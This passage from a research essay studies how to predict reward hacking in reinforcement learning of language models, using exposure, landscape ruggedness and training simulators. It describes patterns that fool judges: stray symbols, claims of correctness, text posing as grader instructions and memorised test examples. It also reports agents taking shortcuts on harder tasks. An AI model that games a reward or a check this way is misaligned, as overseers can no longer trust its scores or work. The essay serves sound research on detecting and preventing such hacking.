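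Finding hacks requires a statistic calculated from both the proxy and a trusted score for the same answers. One option is the correlation between each edit's effects on the two scores. Another is the share of proxy-raising edits that lower the trusted score, which is close to the degree of factoredness that Agogino and Tumer measured for agents. In the table, the correlation is about −0.11 for the baby and 0.34 for the older child, counting each edit as both an addition and a removal. The share is one half in both cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so on its own it can hide an important difference if training favours larger gains in reward.

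Biologists have measured two scores on the same candidates, though for a different purpose. Szendro and colleagues compare drug resistance with drug-free growth for all 16 combinations of four mutations in a malaria gene. The combination with all four mutations had the highest resistance but not the fastest growth. The growth landscape was also more rugged, with sign epistasis in 58 percent of pairs versus 33 percent for resistance. These percentages alone can't show whether the two scores favour different combinations.

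A joint measure taken at the start can also become outdated. In the earlier example of the medical answer with limited space, reminders helped the patient only until the answer was full, so edits to short answers would have shown perfect agreement. A designer could guard against this by also editing the starting policy's longest and highest-scoring answers, since training is likely to move toward them.

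### Edits, noise and cost

Which edits are allowed can determine whether a landscape has false peaks. In the fever example, suppose the designer also allows an edit that replaces the hospital advice with the reassurance. The answer with only the hospital advice then has a better neighbour and is no longer a peak. *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which concerns piano fingering, therefore measures ruggedness separately for each way of encoding the same problem. It also measures neutrality, the tendency of small changes to leave the score unchanged. Neutrality matters for a checklist of yes-or-no criteria because many edits change no verdict.

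Altenberg's counterexample is a reason to use edits that resemble the steps training takes. Differences between the starting policy's own samples are probably a better source of such edits than a designer's invented list. Even then, training may not encounter the bumps these edits reveal, because policy gradient methods such as GRPO smooth the landscape they climb. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) analyses the strengths and limits of this smoothing.

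Judge noise makes every landscape look more rugged. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The interaction combines four scores, so its error has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the −0.20 in the example is only two standard deviations from zero. Scoring each answer 16 times and averaging reduces the interaction's standard deviation to 0.025, but takes 64 scores for one pair of edits.

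Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove the bias in γ. If a typical edit changes a perfectly additive reward by 0.10, this noise lowers the measured γ from 1 to about 0.67. A designer can estimate the noise variance σ² by scoring some answers twice, then subtract 4σ² from the average squared interaction and 2σ² from the average squared effect. For the sign-only version of γ, Ferretti and colleagues suggest treating changes smaller than the measurement error as zero. In the medical edit test, this would require ignoring any change no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

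With 20 possible edits, scoring an answer unedited, with each single edit, and with each pair of edits takes 211 scores, while scoring every combination takes more than a million. Estimating an average takes far fewer than a million. If a quarter of all pairs show sign epistasis, 400 random pairs are enough to estimate that share with a standard error of about two percentage points, but not to count the peaks. For a joint measure, the physicians' ratings are probably the main expense.

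*A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007) proves that no statistic, exact or approximate, that can be computed in polynomial time predicts difficulty in general, unless certain assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. A statistic could still work well on the rewards that designers use, but the designers would have to show that by experiment.

### Measurements on policies and reward models

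Some researchers have analysed landscapes in reinforcement learning to explain why training fails. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that in some environments the expected reward can vary so irregularly with the policy's parameters that it has no gradient to follow. They also estimate local smoothness from samples to detect when training has entered such a region. Their results concern policies that fail to raise their reward, whereas a policy that hacks its reward succeeds in raising it.

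The closest evidence on hacking comes from image generation. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) defines sharpness as the average drop in reward when each image changes slightly in the worst direction. Kim and Sim trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one model of human preference and used two others, PickScore and ImageReward, to stand in for what people actually like. During training, sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. Training on a flattened version of the reward also reduced hacking, which supports the idea that sharpness contributes to it.

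But Kim and Sim measured sharpness during training, so the sharpness may partly be a result of hacking. Two quantities that both change steadily during a run will correlate even if neither affects the other. A sharpness measure would also probably miss the broad slope that a judge's preference for long answers can create.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) measures the size of high-reward regions around text designed to fool process reward models. The model with the largest regions did not give higher rewards for the same text on new problems. *SimHack* (2026) predicts hacking before a training run, but it uses earlier runs rather than landscape statistics.

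No published study appears to have measured a reward's ruggedness before training and then tested whether ruggedness predicts hacking. The medical experiment came close because it combined an edit test with training runs on the same rewards. Adding pairs of edits and having physicians rate a sample of the edited answers would supply the interactions and the joint measure.

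## Predicting which flaw is exploited and when

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a policy produced each kind of flawed answer before training and how often the judge accepted it. From these two rates, they successfully predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first. Nobody has yet predicted hacking from ruggedness, which is more complicated to measure.

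The judges in their study are language models that check answers to mathematics problems against the correct solutions. Such judges sometimes accept an answer with no mathematics in it, such as a single symbol or an assertion that the answer is right. Designers can find these flaws by testing the judge, but they can't tell from the test which flaws matter in training, because the policy may never write the answers that would fool the judge.

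### How often a flaw appears and how often it pays

The false-positive rate of a pattern is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. Its propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist mainly of the pattern. If training samples N answers per step, then

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate,

which is the number of wrongly rewarded answers to expect from this pattern in each step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that fools the judge 90 percent of the time but makes up only 0.5 percent of answers has an exposure of 1.2. The commoner pattern should therefore spread sooner.

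Evolutionary biologists use a similar product. In models where helpful mutations arise one at a time, a variant's chance of taking over depends on both how often mutation produces it and how fit it is. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* describes the extreme case, in which the first helpful mutation takes over before a rival appears. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simulations of biomorphs, the figures that evolve in a computer program by Richard Dawkins. If a variant that mutation produced often had a large enough advantage, it usually took over before a rarer, fitter one had appeared. A fitness landscape contains only the variants' fitness values and neighbours, so it leaves out how often mutation produces each variant.

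To test exposure, Lyu and colleagues needed patterns that the policy would produce. But only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, belonged to any of the study's 14 families of patterns. These families include stray symbols, random characters, claims of correctness and text disguised as an instruction to the grader. Even if a judge had accepted all 19 answers, exposure would have been below 0.03.

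They therefore added the patterns deliberately. Before reinforcement learning, they took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with flawed ones, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the starting policy, so every family received each dose once. Since the doses did not depend on the judges, propensity and false-positive rate varied independently.

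Lyu and colleagues then trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps, using 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. In each run, one of seven judges supplied the only reward, while a hidden program checked which answers were correct. There were 36 main runs. Of these, 24 used four core judges on both hard and easy problems, 9 used three further judges on hard problems, and 3 started from policies without added patterns. The researchers tracked the share of test answers that showed a pattern, were wrong and passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

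### Which pattern came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The table compares exposure with each of its two factors.

| Score before training | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked highest | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate does well on this measure partly because there were many patterns that the judges almost never accepted, and these are easy to rule out. It is much worse at predicting which patterns will be exploited among those that a judge does accept. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest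 propensity.

A judge's general accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned for checking answers was right more often than the model it came from (97.9 against 93.3 percent), yet on hard problems policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

These results come from three starting policies, each fine-tuned on data in which about a quarter of the examples were flawed. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies from new starting points, with only two patterns added and a flawed share of 3 to 3.8 percent. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its factors would predict different patterns, and recorded the predictions before training. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The false-positive rate predicted the wrong pattern in four runs, and propensity did so in the other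 two.

They also repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one pattern, to simulate a patch to the judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern exploited first in the original run, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. Patching the most exposed flaw may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if the next flaw has a similar exposure.

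### When it starts

Exploitation began earlier when exposure was higher. In the 12 main runs, the onset step t and the exposure x of the winning pattern roughly satisfied

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln x,

which is close to t = 280/x. An exposure of 2 gives an onset near step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives one near step 68. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of wrongly rewarded answers to take hold. In practice the number varied between 234 and 804. In the runs with two added patterns, exploitation began at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, because those patterns collected rewards faster than their initial exposure implied.

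Reflection AI's equation for the spread of a behaviour, described earlier, also implies an inverse relation, although this calculation appears in neither work. For a rare pattern p(1 − p) is close to p, so the share of answers that show it grows at the rate 2c × g × p². The time until it becomes common is then about

1 / (2c × g × p).

Here g is the pattern's lead over other answers in standard deviations. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, that lead is

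g = (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

The product g × p refines exposure by also accounting for how well the competing answers do. Lyu and colleagues tested this score in a secondary analysis. It ranked the winner first in all 12 main runs and all six runs with two added patterns, and raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993.

### Hard problems as a condition

Hard problems were those the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it solved five to seven times. Policies with added patterns exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems but in none of the 12 runs on easy ones, even when exposure was as high as 9.4.

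The cause appears to be the way GRPO compares answers within a group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

The easily fooled judges accepted about 20 percent of early answers to hard problems and about 65 percent of early answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and about 0.7 on an easy one, so each wrongly accepted answer moves the policy much further on a hard problem.

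Rejected answers matter as well. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60 percent of the time. On hard problems, where the average answer passes 20 percent of the time, the pattern's lead g is 1.0. On easy problems, where the average answer passes 65 percent of the time, g is about −0.1, so training slowly removes the pattern. The judge wrongly rewards the pattern equally often on both kinds of problem, and the pattern's exposure is the same.

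One weakness of the comparison is that the hard and easy problems came from different collections in different proportions. Lyu and colleagues found the same gap in acceptance within a single collection, but they didn't train policies on that collection alone.

### Takeovers by patterns the judge accepts more often

Exposure predicts only which pattern is exploited first, and another can replace it later. In two of the runs with two added patterns, the first pattern to spread initially appeared in about 2.5 percent of answers and fooled the judge 69 percent of the time. The second initially appeared in about 0.6 percent and fooled the judge 86 percent of the time. The first pattern took hold by step 40 in both runs. The second took hold at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the first.

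This happens because the average that each pattern is compared with rises during training. At the start the judge accepted about 21 percent of all answers, so both patterns did far better than average. Once one pattern fills most groups, the average approaches that pattern's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In all six runs with a later takeover, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. In another run the rival would have had the advantage, but the policy had stopped producing it by then, so the original pattern stayed dominant.

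Early training thus resembles evolution that waits for mutations, where the common variant wins. Later training is more like evolution in a population that already contains several variants, where selection can favour the fittest. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* makes the same distinction. In the classical theory of evolution from existing variation, selection largely determines the outcome and the supply of mutations has little effect. Any pattern with a higher false-positive rate than the predicted winner could therefore take over later, if it survives long enough.

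Lyu and colleagues trained one small model for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers, and studied 14 patterns that other researchers had already described. A larger policy may find patterns that nobody has listed. The experiment also can't show how flawed patterns first arise, because the patterns had to be added by hand. Stronger judges may have fewer flaws and still be unsafe. A newer judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one pattern on 85 percent of problems, though it nearly always rejected the rest.

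### Simulating a training run

A designer who already knows about a flaw may want to predict how long a planned run can continue before hacking takes over. *SimHack*, by researchers from the University of Illinois and Google, addresses this question for models that learn to program. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one, a program could supply its own weak test. In the other, it could memorise the examples shown in the problem. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs hack.

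The simulator doesn't represent the network's parameters. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the policy will write a correct program, a hack or something else. Each simulated step then has three parts:

1. The simulator picks the problems that the planned run would use at that step and draws random outcomes from their probabilities.
2. It scores each outcome relative to the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
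3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it didn't pick.

The third part uses effects the simulator learns from earlier runs, such as how much a rewarded hack on one problem increases hacking on another. Repeating the simulation gives a range of steps at which hacking might begin, which is useful because real runs with identical settings also differ in when it begins.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion under eight training recipes. Each recipe consists of a starting policy, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5 percent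 and a correlation of 0.67, since five runs are too few to average out chance. One of the eight recipes has zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached half of its programs before the runs ended. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent.

They then designed new orders for the problems, picked four that did well in simulation and trained real models on them without fixing the loophole. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct programs before it began. The comparison is somewhat generous to the new orders, because two of the ordinary ones led to early hacking. One put the problems most prone to hacking first, and the other started with the easiest problems.

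The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves computation when a team compares more than about three recipes. Its main limitation is that it needs earlier runs in which the same hack appeared, so it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has detected.

### Whether the starting rate matters

*SimHack* also found that a policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the onset, whereas Lyu and colleagues found earlier onsets at higher exposure. The results probably differ because one study compared patterns within a run and the other compared training recipes. Patterns within a run share a learning rate, an order of problems and the same competition from honest answers. These conditions affect how fast the patterns spread, but have less effect on which comes first. Different recipes change these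 conditions.

The results of Lyu and colleagues partly test this explanation, because replacing hard problems with easy ones changes the recipe. Over all 33 runs with added patterns, a run's highest exposure predicted whether any exploitation would occur, with an AUROC of 0.865. Within the 21 runs on hard problems, the AUROC was 0.981. Lyu and colleagues also related exposure to onset across separate runs, which had different judges and starting policies but the same hard problems and settings. Researchers can therefore use exposure to compare runs as well as patterns, provided that the recipe stays the same.

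Exposure also explains some effects of the training recipe. *SimHack* reports that hacking starts earlier when the policy writes more programs per problem, which raises N and therefore the number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. Starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later. Correct programs are rare on hard problems, so a successful hack stands out more, as it did on the hard mathematics problems.

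But the recipe doesn't explain everything. *SimHack* counts some failed hacking attempts and some correct programs as hacks, so its initial hacking rate doesn't measure how often the reward was wrong. Within single runs in the environment where programs could memorise the visible examples, openly memorised answers were rare at first, and faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were much more common. Both earned the full reward, yet the memorised answers eventually dominated.

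The refined score may explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of all programs are honest but faulty, and a fifth of those pass the examples, while 1 percent are memorised and nearly all of those pass. Faulty programs then earn about six times as many wrong rewards as memorised ones. But if the average program also passes a fifth of the time, writing a faulty program gives no advantage, while memorising gives a large one. Another possible cause is that memorising works on every problem, and varied training may favour such strategies, as described earlier.

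EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a similar change from accidental to deliberate hacks, although in a model trained on examples of hacks rather than by reinforcement. At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5 percent of 56 successful hacks. By a later checkpoint, that share had fallen to 16.7 percent of 192.

The logs of the 325 programming runs would allow a better test. One could sort the hacks into types, calculate each type's exposure before training, and check which type appeared first in each run. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

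### Flaws that replace an honest answer and flaws that add to it

Easy problems prevented exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, but they don't always. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a small Llama model to write short texts that had to satisfy several stated rules, such as a fixed number of sentences. The reward also contained a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The company varied how the stated rules counted toward the reward and recorded the point in training at which half of the texts contained the word.

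| How the stated rules counted | Reward from the stated rules | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold together | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

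The hack spread fastest when the model could not do the stated task at all, second fastest when the task was trivial, and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it. In the first two cases, nearly all answers in a group earn the same reward from the stated task, so only the hidden bonus distinguishes them. GRPO's scaling then gives a tiny bonus as much influence as a large one.

In the mathematics experiment, a stray symbol replaces a solution, so it competes with honest answers for the same reward, and on an easy problem the honest answer usually wins. The word "silver" can instead be added to an honest answer to earn extra reward. Reminders in a medical answer are also additions, so training on easy cases probably won't prevent them.

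Joint scoring can also speed up a hack that earns its reward outside the joint condition. In the top row of the table, requiring all the rules at once removed the only reward competing with the bonus, which lies outside that condition. The same could happen with a judge that gives higher scores to confident language in general. In the medical experiment, by contrast, joint groups reduced padding because padding had earned its reward inside the checklist. Prime Intellect doesn't report repeated runs, so small differences between the rows may be chance.

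Prime Intellect also tried to block the hack by adding a rule against the letter "v", which appears in "silver", but this made hacking easier. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule limited how much the model could improve on the honest task.

When a flaw rewards adding a feature to an answer, how soon the policy exploits it also depends on the rest of the answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one artificial bias per run, a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. In the two runs where it started latest, the odds of finding the feature in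 a successful answer were only a little over half the odds in an unsuccessful one.

The bonus is the same in every run, but a feature that appears mostly in bad answers loses some of that gain through the honest part of the score. A simple count of exposure misses this effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features in the two runs without hacking were too rare for the policy to find in time, but they didn't test this.

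### Longer and harder tasks

Difficulty also matters after training. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek practical computer tasks, such as analysing log files, that allowed shortcuts. Each task had a standard version and a harder one with the same possible shortcuts but more data, tighter limits and other such obstacles. An honest solution typically took 12 actions in the standard version and 23 in the harder one.

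All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder version. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0 to 1.8 percent. The second increase is too small to be convincing by itself, but the agreement across models is strong evidence that harder tasks lead to more shortcuts. A low rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on hard ones.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps. The share of chains containing a shortcut rose moderately up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. One would expect a steadier rise if longer chains only offered more opportunities. The fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself, because the test uses hidden data, and Thaman argues that shortcuts become more attractive at that point. The exact position of the jump is uncertain, because there were only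 five chains of each length per model, or 65 of each length in all. The reported average of 8.1 percent for five-step chains amounts to about five chains with a shortcut.

This benchmark measures how often finished models use shortcuts, so it can't show how training produced the habit. It does suggest that designers should measure this propensity on tasks as long and hard as those in training, because short, easy tasks would give too low a figure.

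### Flaws the starting policy almost never shows

Counting works only for patterns that appear in the sample. In another experiment, Prime Intellect asked for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded the use of a single hidden word.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
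| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent of stories by step 100, and Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a hack but doesn't prevent it. For words with a starting rate above about 1 percent, it found that each doubling of the rate brought the hack three to five steps earlier, a weaker effect than the inverse relation of Lyu and colleagues. All the percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the starting rates came from a sample of 640 stories, with "Tuesday" in just one. The low rates are therefore too imprecise to show which relation is right.

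In a small model where Soubki and colleagues could calculate every probability, a trait that no output showed could neither rise nor fall in frequency. A policy can reach a flaw whose rate is exactly zero only through other changes, and landscape statistics could provide information about such flaws that sampling does not.

Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of worthless answers that combine three habits, say a confident opening, a particular layout and an invented reference. If each habit appears independently in 2 percent of answers, all three appear together in 8 answers per million. A sample of 4,000 answers, the number Lyu and colleagues used, would almost certainly contain none. Exposure would be about 0.002, which looks harmless.

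Whether the combination of the three habits is harmless depends on how the judge scores each habit on its own. If each one alone raises the score, training makes all three more common. Once each appears in 30 percent of answers, 2.7 percent of answers combine all three and exposure is about 6, higher than for many patterns that policies exploited in the mathematics runs. If each habit lowers the score without the others, training removes them and the policy never finds the combination.

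The designer can distinguish these cases before training by using the edit tests described earlier to score all eight combinations of the three habits. With 20 habits there are 1,140 possible sets of three, which is too many to check, but the share of pairs with sign epistasis is easier to estimate. If that share is low, the effect of each habit by itself predicts fairly well which ones training will combine. If it is high, those individual effects predict poorly where training leads, and the designer would have to measure exposure again during the run.

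Studies of tasks solved without hacking show that a policy can reach answers it never sampled at first if the reward gives partial credit along the way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming problems that the starting model never solved. Training first rewarded programs for each test they passed, and the rate of full solutions stayed below 1 percent. When training switched to rewarding only full solutions, the model suddenly found the right strategy and solved nearly all the problems. A hack that earns partial credit could presumably emerge in the same way.

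Partial credit doesn't always lead a policy to the full behaviour. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), partial credit raised the rate of one behaviour from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent. But a model previously trained to avoid the behaviour only increased its average reward to about 0.6 and never produced the full behaviour. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that partial credit failed on a graph search task, while a simple change to the training data succeeded. To judge whether a policy can reach a distant flaw, a designer should therefore also look for easier prompts on which a simpler version of the flaw already works.

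EleutherAI tried to detect rare hacks more directly. It started the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to a hack, recorded how often a hack followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text unprompted. This method, a form of importance sampling, gave positive estimates from the start for four types of hack that ordinary sampling missed until the 25th training step.

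However, its estimates for all hacks together were too low by a factor of 300 to 100,000 at the early checkpoints. The added text described deliberate hacking, while most early hacks were accidental. The trend in the estimates separated types of hack that later became common from those that didn't, but this was an easy test because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on hacks.

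A policy may not learn to exploit a flaw even after it has done so and been rewarded. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) presents examples that models failed to learn although some of their answers earned a reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covers 26 types of hack in programming problems, reports that reinforcement learning produced hacking less readily than the group had expected, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to another. Exposure counts wrong rewards but doesn't measure how well a model generalises from them.
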